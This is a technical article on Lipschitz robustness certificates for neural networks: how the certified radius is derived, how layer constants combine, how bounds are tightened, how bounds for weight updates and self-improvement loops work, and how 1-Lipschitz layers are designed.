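# Lipschitz robustness certificates across network layers and repeated self-improvement updates

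## What a Lipschitz certificate guarantees

A Lipschitz certificate proves that a neural network's prediction for a particular input will stay the same under any change to that input smaller than a computed size. The size depends on how far the winning class is ahead of its nearest rival and on the network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input.

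Interest in such proofs grew out of a weakness that researchers described in 2013 and 2014. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the discovery to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by solving an optimisation problem over its input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. An adversarial example looks to a person like the original picture, but the network assigns it a different class. Random perturbations this small rarely change the class, but an optimisation routine can find ones that do with little computation.

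Many defences followed, but a good number of them withstood the attacks their authors had tried and then failed against a stronger or better-tuned one. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives two examples. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own outputs, was among the most prominent defences until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner built attacks that deceived it. Soon after the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations announced its accepted papers, Anish Athalye and colleagues reported that many of the defences in them did not adequately protect networks. Testing a defence against known attacks supports a conclusion about those attacks, whereas a certificate has to cover every perturbation up to some size, including those nobody has thought of.

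### Deriving the radius

A classifier F takes an input x and returns one score per class; its prediction is the class with the highest score. F has Lipschitz bound L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L, which is to say the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two inputs. The function 3x has constant 3. For a smooth function with a single output, the constant equals the steepest slope anywhere. Most feed-forward networks have a finite constant, though standard attention layers, the core of today's language models, do not.

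The inequality applies to the scores before any final softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities). It cannot hold for the predicted class, because the class jumps at a decision boundary.

The margin M at an input x is the winning class's score minus the highest other score. Brau and colleagues use this definition, which doesn't require the true label and therefore works on a deployed system. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead subtract the highest other score from the true class's score, so a misclassified input has a negative margin and gets no radius.

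Now perturb x by δ. Let y be the winning class at x and j any other class, and write a for the change in y's score and b for the change in j's score. Before the perturbation y was ahead of j by at least M, so afterwards

F_y(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ) ≥ M + a − b ≥ M − (|a| + |b|).

The numbers a and b are two entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most L·‖δ‖. Hence

a² + b² ≤ L²·‖δ‖².

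To get from the squares to the sum |a| + |b|, expand (|a| + |b|)² = a² + b² + 2|a||b|. Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative, 2|a||b| is at most a² + b², and so

|a| + |b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

Class y therefore stays ahead of j by at least M − √2·L·‖δ‖. That quantity is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is below

r = M / (√2 · L),

and because j stood for any rival, y still wins. This r is the certified radius.

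The output vector can move by at most L·‖δ‖ in total. The gap between the winner's score and the rival's shrinks most when the winner's falls by L·‖δ‖/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount, which gives the factor of √2. Letting each score move by the full L·‖δ‖ would give a factor of 2, but the two movements together would exceed the limit. The factor depends on how distance is measured. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) use Hölder's inequality to prove that, in general, the factor is 2 to the power 1 − 1/p when the p-norm measures both inputs and outputs. It is 1 when distance means the sum of the absolute changes (p = 1) and 2 when it means the largest single change (p = ∞), because each score can then move by the full L·‖δ‖.

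Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a finer version for networks that end in a fully connected layer. Let w_i be the row of weights that produces score i, and let L_sub be a Lipschitz bound for the layers before the last one. The lead of y over j then changes by at most L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖δ‖. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all other classes j, of y's original lead over j divided by L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖. This radius accounts for which classes the last layer can easily confuse.

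In both versions, L may be any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A loose bound only shrinks the certified radius, but the certificate is invalid if L is less than the true constant.

### What the numbers look like

Suppose a network gives its winning class a score of 2.1 and the runner-up 0.7, a margin of 1.4. If L = 1, the certified radius is 1.4/1.414 = 0.99. If the best available bound is L = 40, the certified radius for the same scores is only 0.025.

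Researchers commonly test image classifiers at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The certified radius is about seven times this for the network with L = 1, and less than a fifth of it for the network with L = 40. The test radius allows only small changes to an image. An attacker could shift one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness levels, or shift all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image equally, by about two thirds of a level each.

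Tsuzuku and colleagues combined the layer bounds of an ordinarily trained network into an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find by searching. Most of the lost radius therefore came from the looseness of the bound. The network's median certified radius was 0.012, while the DeepFool attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to change the prediction. The distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the certified radius and the size of the perturbation an attack finds. Because the certified radius is only a lower bound on that distance, a small one is weak evidence of fragility.

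A network with a large margin can still be fragile. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, for two networks. A standard ResNet-56 starts with a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula, any valid L for that network must be at least roughly 100. The other network has L = 1 by construction. It certifies a radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34 but is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 fails.

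### Stable predictions and correct ones

The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, whether or not it is correct. If the network confidently misclassifies a lorry as a ship, it will also classify every image within the certified radius as a ship. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

The guarantee also holds only for the distance measure used to compute it. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network on 28 × 28 pixel images and certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02, which rules out any single-pixel attack for more than half of the test images. But if all 784 pixels change at once, that radius allows a change of only 0.036 per pixel. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had certified changes of 0.1 per pixel on more than 94 per cent of examples, using the same architecture and a method that needs far more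 computation. Which network is more robust depends on which changes the attacker can make. Neither distance suits a picture shifted sideways by one pixel, which can fall far outside both certified regions even though a person would see the same picture. Certificates for text need a different distance, such as the number of characters or tokens inserted, deleted or replaced.

Average certified radius is a poor measure of quality, because a network that returns the same class for every input is perfectly stable but useless. The usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least a stated size ε. If a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 550 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.141, its certified robust accuracy at ε = 0.141 is 55 per cent. Certified robust accuracy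 equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. It is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and stable within ε. An attack gives an upper bound. If an attack changes the predicted class of 150 of the 800 images within a radius of 0.141, the true share is between 55 and 65 per cent.

### Other defences

Adversarial training is the standard defence that comes without a proof. During training, an attack perturbs each input to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the perturbed version. This often makes networks much harder to fool, but the attack only approximates the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to untried attacks. Exact verification encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints, which a solver uses to determine whether an adversarial example exists within the chosen region.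 The problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case. Most current verifiers solve an easier, approximate problem and sometimes return no answer. Randomised smoothing works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, takes a majority vote of the network's predictions, and calculates a certified radius from the size of the majority. The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not the original network, and holds with a chosen probability; a higher probability requires more evaluations. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and takes one evaluation once L is known, but the network must be designed and trained to keep L small while still separating the classes.

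### Updates and self-improvement loops

A Lipschitz certificate applies to a network with fixed weights. An update is any change to those weights, from one gradient step to a full round of retraining. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) write it as θ′ = θ + u, where θ lists all the weights and u is the proposed change, whatever data or algorithm produced it.

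In a self-improvement loop, a system repeatedly produces, or helps produce, updates to itself. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) models this as a system that proposes new parameters at each step and a gate that accepts or rejects them before they take effect. The gate must use little computation, because a full safety check by exhaustive simulation or formal proof takes too much to repeat at every step. As of 2026, AI systems already carry out parts of this loop. They train on data they generate and do some AI research, though people still largely choose which research is worth doing. They also revise their own outputs, but this is not an update because it does not change the weights.

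Network layers compose as functions. Each layer acts on the output of the one before, so their Lipschitz bounds multiply. Although people also speak of "composing" updates, this argument does not carry straight over to them because the mathematics differs.

After n updates, the initial weights θ become θ + u₁ + … + uₙ. If no update is longer than s, the weights have moved by at most n·s, so a thousand updates of length 0.01 can move them a distance of 10. The updated network is not a composition of the earlier ones, so its Lipschitz constant need not be the product of theirs. Bounding it requires either a calculation from the new weights or a proof that the updates preserved an existing bound.

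If a map T has Lipschitz constant c, then n applications of T stretch distances by at most cⁿ. When c is below 1, T is a contraction, and by the Banach fixed-point theorem the sequence x, T(x), T(T(x)), … converges to the same point from any starting x. Luo and colleagues describe using this to recover the input of a layer y = x + g(x) by iterating x ← y − g(x), which works if g is a contraction. This guarantee would cover a self-improvement loop only if every round applied the same map from old weights to new ones and someone had proved that c < 1 for that map. A system that gathers new data or rewrites its own training procedure changes the map between rounds. Even if the weights did converge, the theorem would not show that the resulting network is safe.

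### Certificates over inputs and over weights

The radius r is an input-space certificate, which covers one fixed network on all inputs near a given input. A parameter-space certificate covers all networks whose weights lie near given weights, on a fixed set of inputs or scenarios. The two use different Lipschitz constants. For the function w·x, the constant is |w| with respect to the input and |x| with respect to the weight. If w = 1 and x = 100, changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01, while changing the weight by 0.01 changes the output by 1. If x can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds the effect of changing the weight, which is one reason parameter-space certificates cover only a restricted set of inputs.

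The closest counterpart to the radius is in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), which bounds how far the margin between two classes can fall when a perturbation of limited size changes the weights of one, several or all layers. Later work uses such bounds to decide which updates to allow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a connected region of weights around the current ones in which every network meets a specification, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. They move any proposed update that lands outside the region back into it. If the current weights meet the specification, a region containing only those weights qualifies but allows no learning, so the aim is to find a large region. Because the specification is an average over a data distribution, it does not protect each individual prediction, and estimating it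 from a finite sample adds a probability of error. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by computing the largest box of weights within which a policy stays safe on a given set of states. Scrivens's ball verifier replaces the box with a ball of radius m/L, where m is the minimum distance the current controller keeps from any obstacle and L bounds how fast its path changes with its weights.

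These precedents are evidence against the claim in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) that every robustness notion in the verification literature perturbs the input. The paper's result on weights is more useful. Deciding whether every ReLU network in a box of weights satisfies a specification is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems that ask whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. Theorists generally expect that class to be harder than exact verification over inputs. The two problems differ because a ReLU network with fixed weights is piecewise linear in its input, whereas fixing the input leaves an output that is piecewise polynomial in the weights, since weights in successive layers multiply one another. Convolutional layers add a further complication because they apply the same few stored weights at every position of an image,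 so changing one weight affects the computation at every position.

Neither a certificate for weight updates nor one for input perturbations implies the other. An update inside a certified region of weights may preserve average accuracy on 10,000 test images and still move a decision boundary very close to one of them. The old network's certified radius at that image was computed from its margin and Lipschitz constant L, so the radius is no longer guaranteed after the first update unless there is a bound on how much both can have changed.

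## Multiplying layer constants and tightening the product

The certificate requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The simplest way to get one is to bound each layer's constant and multiply the results.

### The product rule

Suppose g passes its output to f, and write Lip(f) for the Lipschitz constant of f. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(f) · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g) · ‖x − x′‖.

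The first inequality applies the Lipschitz condition for f to the points g(x) and g(x′). The second applies the condition for g to x and x′. Since Lip(f∘g) is the smallest factor that works for every pair of inputs,

Lip(f∘g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g).

For a network of K layers, take g to be the first K − 1 layers together and f to be the last one, then repeat the argument on g. The result is

Lip(f_K ∘ … ∘ f₁) ≤ Lip(f_K) · … · Lip(f₁).

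Any upper bound on a layer's constant can replace the exact value in the product, as long as each layer's output and the next layer's input are measured in the same norm.

Layer constants slightly above 1 compound quickly. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.1 each have a product of about 117, and a network with a margin of 1.4 would then have a certified radius of 0.008. If each constant were 1.01, the product would be 1.64 and the radius would be 0.60.

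### Constants of standard layers

| Part of the network | Lipschitz constant under Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Dense layer Wx + b | Spectral norm of W |
| Convolution | Spectral norm of the full image-to-image map |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Softmax | 1/2 |
| GELU | About 1.13 |
| Max pooling, separate windows | 1 |
| Average pooling over n values, separate windows | 1/√n |
| Residual block x + g(x) | At most 1 + Lip(g) |
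| Layer normalisation | None, unless a constant stabilises the division |
| Dot-product attention | None on unbounded inputs |

In a dense layer, the bias cancels from the difference between two outputs, because (Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′). The layer stretches x − x′ most when it points along the top singular direction of W, by a factor equal to W's largest singular value. This value is the spectral norm of W, so the spectral norm is the layer's exact Lipschitz constant.

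A convolution is also linear, so its constant is the spectral norm of the matrix that maps the whole input image to the output image. The Euclidean length of the kernel can underestimate this constant. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 2, 1) has length 2.45 but multiplies a constant signal by 4. Brau and colleagues describe an exact calculation for circular convolutions, which wrap around at the edges of the image. The Fourier transform preserves distances and turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, with one row and one column per channel. The constant is the largest spectral norm of these matrices.

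Activation functions such as ReLU act on each coordinate separately. If the function's output never changes by more than c times the change in its input, each coordinate difference grows by at most a factor of c, and so does the length of the whole difference vector. Luo and colleagues derived the activation constants in the table and checked them numerically. They point out that earlier papers gave 1 for both sigmoid and softmax. Those values are valid upper bounds, so the old certificates still hold but are smaller than necessary. Using a constant that is too small is a more serious error. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, has a constant slightly above 1. Treating it as 1-Lipschitz in a network with 24 GELU layers may understate the product by a factor of 19.

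Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, note that this operation never increases distance. This holds because the maximum of a set of numbers cannot change by more than the largest change in any one of them. The argument covers a single window and extends to an image only if the windows do not overlap. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, one pixel can belong to four windows and change all four outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 2.

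A residual block adds its input x to the output of a branch g. By the triangle inequality, the change in x + g(x) is at most the change in x plus the change in g(x), so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(g). Fifty blocks whose branches each have a constant of 0.1 therefore give the product of 117 above. This bound can overestimate the constant because changes in the two terms can partly cancel. For example, the block x − ReLU(x) equals the smaller of x and 0, so its constant is 1, but the formula gives 2.

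For networks with arbitrary skip connections, Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most the sum, over all routes from input to output, of the product of the constants along each route. Where all routes pass through a single point between blocks, they recommend bounding each block and multiplying the bounds, which they describe as much tighter. However, if each block's bound is also a sum over routes, the two results are equal, because expanding the product gives exactly one term per route. Multiplying then only saves computation, since fifty residual blocks have 2⁵⁰ routes but only 50 factors.

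Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Brau and colleagues observe that its Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. For example, it maps (ε, −ε) and (−ε, ε) to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), however small ε is. Standard implementations add a small number η to the variance, which caps the constant at 1/√η times the largest learned scale. With the common choice η = 0.00001, the cap is about 316 if the largest scale is 1, and two such layers contribute a factor of about 100,000 to the product.

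### Why attention has no finite constant

An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens. The input determines both the weights and the vectors being averaged, so the layer does not apply a fixed matrix, and its sensitivity depends on how large the input is.

Three tokens that are single numbers, t, s and −s, are enough to show the problem. Set every weight matrix to 1. The new value of the first token is

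[t·exp(t²) + s·exp(ts) − s·exp(−ts)] / [exp(t²) + exp(ts) + exp(−ts)].

At t = 0 the three weights are equal, and the slope of this expression with respect to t is (1 + 2s²)/3. The slope is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. When the other two tokens are far apart, a tiny change in t shifts weight from one to the other and changes the average a lot. The slope grows without bound as s increases, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant. The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, but this doesn't bound the layer's slope because the dot products that feed the softmax can change arbitrarily fast.

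An attention head has a finite Lipschitz bound if its inputs have limited size. Luo and colleagues quote a bound from Valérie Castin and colleagues that, for large inputs, grows with the square of the input size R and the square root of the number of tokens. With 100 tokens, R = 10 and both weight norms in the formula equal to 1, the bound for one head is about 3,500, so multiplying several factors of that size gives a bound too large to be a useful certificate.

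### Why the product is loose

The product rule combines the worst case of every layer, even if no input triggers all of them together. Consider two layers with a ReLU between them and the weights

W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2).

Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. The first coordinate of the output is 0.5 · ReLU(2x₁) = ReLU(x₁), and the second is 2 · ReLU(0.5x₂) = ReLU(x₂). The whole network is therefore a ReLU, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound is loose because the second layer halves the coordinate that the first layer doubles. Stacking 50 copies of this network leaves the function unchanged, since applying ReLU again does not change non-negative numbers, but the product bound rises to 4⁵⁰, roughly 10³⁰.

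The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most, once mapped to that layer's output, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. SeqLip, a method by Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman that Luo and colleagues review, measures this alignment for each pair of neighbouring layers and reduces the product to account for it. Its formula gives 3 for the diagonal example. If very wide layers each stretched one direction far more than the rest, and these directions were random and independent across layers, the product would be too large by a factor of about π at each boundary between layers, or about 30,000 in total for ten layers. Trained layers are not independent, so this figure illustrates how loose the product can be but cannot be used to correct it.

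Calculating the exact constant would remove the slack, but Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that this is NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer. A hidden layer of N ReLU neurons can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and nobody knows a general way to find the worst one in polynomial time. According to Luo and colleagues, Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis later showed that even approximating the constant is intractable under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logical satisfiability problems are. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists exact methods, including integer programming and branch-and-bound search, all of which take exponential time. Practical methods instead aim for an upper bound that is smaller than the product and still feasible to compute.

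### Separating the linear half of an activation

ReLU(z) equals ½z + ½|z|. Substituting this into a network with one hidden layer gives

W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) = ½ · W₂W₁x + ½ · W₂|W₁x|.

The first term is linear and has constant ½‖W₂W₁‖, where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. Taking absolute values never increases distance, so the second term has a constant of at most ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. The sum of these two values is a valid Lipschitz bound, and it never exceeds ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ because ‖W₂W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. In the diagonal example, W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, so the bound is ½ · 1 + ½ · 4 = 2.5.

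Combettes and Pesquet developed this idea for any number of layers. They call an activation α-averaged if it is a mixture of the identity, with weight 1 − α, and some function that never increases distance, with weight α. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid all qualify with α = ½. For three ReLU layers their bound is

¼ · (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖).

The number of terms doubles with each added layer, but the paper also gives a recursion that reuses the bounds for shorter networks. For 50 layers, the recursion requires 1,275 spectral norms, whereas the full sum would have 2⁴⁹ terms. For activations such as sine or absolute value, which need α = 1, the bound equals the product and so offers no improvement over it.

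Combettes and Pesquet measured the gain on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. The averaged bound was 67 per cent of the product of the layer constants on average, and 51 per cent in the best case. This improvement is useful but modest, and results from such small networks with random weights are weak evidence of how much a deep trained network would gain.

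A second bound in the same paper applies when the activation acts on each coordinate separately, as ReLU does. It is the largest spectral norm of W₃Λ₂W₂Λ₁W₁, where Λ₁ and Λ₂ range over all diagonal matrices with entries 0 or 1. Each choice represents one pattern of active neurons. This bound averaged 45 per cent of the product in the experiment, and it gives the exact answer of 1 for the diagonal example. It is impractical to compute for larger networks because the number of patterns doubles with every extra neuron, and the 16 hidden neurons in the experiment already have 65,536. Networks with only non-negative weights are an exception, because the norm is largest when every neuron is active and the bound reduces to ‖W₃W₂W₁‖.

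Even checking all activation patterns can overestimate the constant. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is simply x, with constant 1, but the pattern bound is 2 because it includes the case in which both neurons are active, which no input produces. If both neurons had a bias of 1, the network would be ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has slope 2 for x between −1 and 1 because both neurons are active there. A bound that uses only the weights must hold for both networks, so it cannot be below 2.

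Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, reached a closely related bound from control theory, which they call LipLT. It also handles residual layers of the form Hx + G·φ(Wx), where φ is the activation. The simple bound for such a layer with ReLU is ‖H‖ + ‖G‖‖W‖. Moving the linear half of the activation into the first term changes it to

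‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖,

which keeps the cancellation that the triangle inequality threw away. For the block x − ReLU(x) it gives ½ + ½ = 1, the true constant, where the simple formula gives 2. With H = 0 it is identical to the averaged bound for one hidden layer.

For a deep network, LipLT makes the same substitution in every layer and expands the result. The output becomes a linear function of the input plus a remainder from each layer. The bound for each remainder uses the Lipschitz bound for the layers before it, so the algorithm can work from the first layer to the last. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that the result is never worse than the product. They report that in practice it is significantly better and takes a comparable amount of computation when implemented for graphics processors. They also say that it is less accurate than semidefinite programming, which cannot handle models as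 large.

### Semidefinite programmes

LipSDP, which an earlier team led by Fazlyab introduced in 2019, uses more information about the activations. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δz_i be the resulting change in the input to hidden neuron i, and Δa_i the change in its output. If the slope of the activation stays between 0 and 1, the output moves in the same direction as the input and no further, so

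Δa_i · (Δz_i − Δa_i) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron a non-negative multiplier t_i and searches for the smallest ρ such that

‖W₂Δa‖² + 2 · Σ t_i · Δa_i · (Δz_i − Δa_i) ≤ ρ · ‖Δx‖²

for every possible Δx and Δa, where Δz = W₁Δx. For changes that the network can actually produce, the sum is never negative. Dropping it leaves ‖W₂Δa‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², which makes √ρ a Lipschitz bound. The condition on ρ and the multipliers is equivalent to requiring that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem for which standard solvers exist.

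The diagonal example is small enough to solve by hand, with t₁ = 0.25 and t₂ = 4. If a stands for Δa₁ and x for Δx₁, the left side for the first coordinate is 0.25a² + 0.5a(2x − a) = ax − 0.25a². This equals x² − (x − a/2)², so it never exceeds x². The second coordinate works the same way, with (x − 2a)² as the subtracted square. Hence ρ = 1, and LipSDP finds the true constant. However, LipSDP ignores the biases, and for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) it returns 2, the same as the pattern bound.

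The original paper also allowed a full matrix of multipliers, with terms that link different neurons. Other researchers found counterexamples to that version, so its results may not be valid bounds. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) keeps the matrix diagonal, with one multiplier per neuron as above, to avoid this problem. Whether an old LipSDP bound can be reused as a certificate depends on which version produced it.

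The main obstacle is size, because the matrix in the programme covers all the layers at once and so grows with depth. But its non-zero blocks only link neighbouring layers, so a sequence of smaller checks can replace the single large one. *ECLipsE* (2024) uses this structure in two algorithms that process the network layer by layer. The paper reports that they run much faster than earlier methods and return comparable bounds.

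A later comparison in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that the main algorithm is nearly as tight as LipSDP and uses memory that does not grow with depth, while the faster one, ECLipsE-Fast, usually gives looser bounds. ECLipsE scales less well to convolutional networks because it treats each convolution as a dense layer. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, but on a 32 × 32 image its dense matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. *ECLipsE* left convolution-specific methods and residual networks to future work.

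### Constants valid near one input

A certificate for one input x only covers points near x, so it does not need a global Lipschitz bound. If L_R is a Lipschitz bound that holds within distance R of x, the certified radius is the smaller of R and M/(√2 · L_R). The earlier network, with a margin of M = 1.4 and a global bound of 40, had a certified radius of 0.025. If a local bound of 15 holds within R = 0.05, the formula gives 0.066, but the certified radius is only 0.05 because the local bound does not apply to points further away. Increasing R raises that limit but usually raises L_R too.

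In ReLU networks, much of the local improvement comes from neurons that stay inactive near the input. If a first-layer neuron has weights w and pre-activation z = w·x + b < 0, it stays inactive for every perturbation smaller than |z|/‖w‖. Within that distance, deleting its row from the first weight matrix and its column from the second doesn't change the output and may reduce the spectral norms. In the diagonal example at the point (−1, 1), the first neuron has pre-activation −2 and a weight vector of length 2, so it stays inactive within distance 1. Deleting it leaves norms of 0.5 and 2, whose product is 1. At (1, 1) both neurons are active and the product is still 4.

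Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extend this reasoning to deep networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and found that at most half of the neurons in each layer were active for any test image. They report that their local constants were typically two to three times smaller than the global one. That would double or triple the certified radius, provided the radius remains within the distance at which the chosen neurons stay inactive.

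Other methods track the range of every neuron's input as x varies over the region. Fast-Lip, which Luo and colleagues describe, sorts neurons into those that are always active, those that are always inactive and those that might switch, then uses these groups to bound the gradient. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses similar information in the semidefinite approach by giving each neuron its own slope range. A neuron that is always active has slope exactly 1, which constrains the problem far more than a slope anywhere between 0 and 1. These ranges depend on the biases, so they can exclude activation patterns that a global method has to allow.

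The advantage fades as the region grows. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* notes that the ranges become uninformative on large domains. It adds that at small enough radii, polynomial-time algorithms can calculate the local constant to any accuracy. A ReLU network is linear in a small enough neighbourhood of almost every input, so its constant there is the spectral norm of one matrix. But that neighbourhood may be far smaller than the perturbations to be certified. A local bound also requires a new calculation for each input.

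Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the distance limit by fixing only one of the two points. Their anchored Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function stretches the distance between x and any other point. For tanh at x = 2 it is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1. The anchored constant is sufficient for a certificate because a certificate always has x as one of its two points. It also obeys a product rule, with each layer anchored at the previous layer's output for x. It gives no improvement for ReLU, because even for a neuron with input −5, the stretch approaches 1 as the other point increases.

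### Estimates from below

All the bounds so far are at least as large as the true constant. Two popular procedures instead approach the value they estimate from below, and using their output as L is a common mistake.

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a matrix W. It starts from a random vector, multiplies repeatedly by W and its transpose, and rescales to length 1 after each multiplication. The estimate is uᵀWv, where u and v are the latest unit vectors. It can't exceed the spectral norm, because uᵀWv is at most ‖Wv‖ when u has length 1, and ‖Wv‖ is at most the spectral norm when v has length 1. Luo and colleagues give this formula but incorrectly describe the result as an upper-bound estimate. The estimate converges to the spectral norm from below, and does so slowly if the two largest singular values are close together.

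Small errors compound here too. If the estimated norm of each layer in a 50-layer network is 2.5 per cent too low, the product is only 28 per cent of its true value, and the claimed radius is about three and a half times too large. If the slack in the product rule exceeds this error, there are still no adversarial examples within the claimed radius, but the calculation has not proved it.

Repeated matrix multiplication can also give an upper bound on the largest singular value of W. The trace of (WᵀW)^q is the sum of the 2q-th powers of W's singular values. Its 2q-th root is never below the largest singular value, because the sum includes that value's 2q-th power and the other terms are non-negative. With 1,000 singular values and q = 256, the bound is at most 1.4 per cent too high. Reaching q = 256 takes eight successive squarings of WᵀW, which is more computation than a few steps of power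 iteration but still manageable for a moderately sized dense layer.

The second procedure samples gradients. A network's constant is at least as large as the gradient norm at any point, so the largest norm in a sample is a lower bound on the constant. The function 100·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.501) has slope 100 on an interval of length 0.001 and slope 0 elsewhere. A sample of 1,000 random points between 0 and 1 has a 37 per cent chance of missing that interval, which would make the estimated constant 0. The CLEVER method fits an extreme-value distribution to the sampled gradient norms to predict their maximum. The prediction is often close, but Luo and colleagues stress that it is not a formal certificate.

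Lower estimates still help show how tight an upper bound is. Combettes and Pesquet constructed a two-layer network with 2 × 2 weight matrices whose product bound is 66.29. Their averaged bound is 60.50, and a version that uses the structure of the activation gives 59.54. They then applied one small perturbation and measured a stretch of 58.18. The true constant therefore lies between 58.18 and 59.54, so the upper bound can be tightened by at most another 2.3 per cent.

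## Building layers that keep the product at one

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product is at most 1 at any depth, and the certified radius is M/√2. Designers build this constraint in from the start because measuring an ordinary network after training gives poor bounds. Ordinary training doesn't keep spectral norms small, and multiplying the layers' constants loosens the bound further.

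The value 1 is only a convention. Multiplying all the scores by 5 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 5, so the radius does not change.

### Why orthogonal layers do better than bounded ones

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if no singular value of its weight matrix exceeds 1. In an orthogonal layer, every singular value equals 1. When layers are 1-Lipschitz but not orthogonal, the product bound can be loose. For example, applying diag(1, 0.5) and then diag(0.5, 1) halves every vector, so the true constant is 0.5, but the product bound is 1 and the certified radius is half of what it could be. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for orthogonal layers.

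Small singular values also slow down training. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the loss by the transposes of the weight matrices, which have the same singular values. As Singla and Feizi (2022) explain in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, a 1-Lipschitz layer can therefore only preserve or shorten the gradient. If each of 30 layers keeps 90 per cent of the gradient's length, only 4 per cent remains at the first layer. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed gradient norm preservation to fix this, so that every layer passes the gradient back at full length. This requires orthogonal weights and an activation whose Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives) is also orthogonal.

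The Sandwich layer places a ReLU between two matrices and bounds the Lipschitz constant of the three parts jointly. The technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) reports severe gradient vanishing in one small convolutional network of these layers, where the gradient norm fell from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first. The problem may be specific to deep networks of this kind, since *LipKernel* (2024) found that Sandwich layers did slightly better than its own method in much shallower networks.

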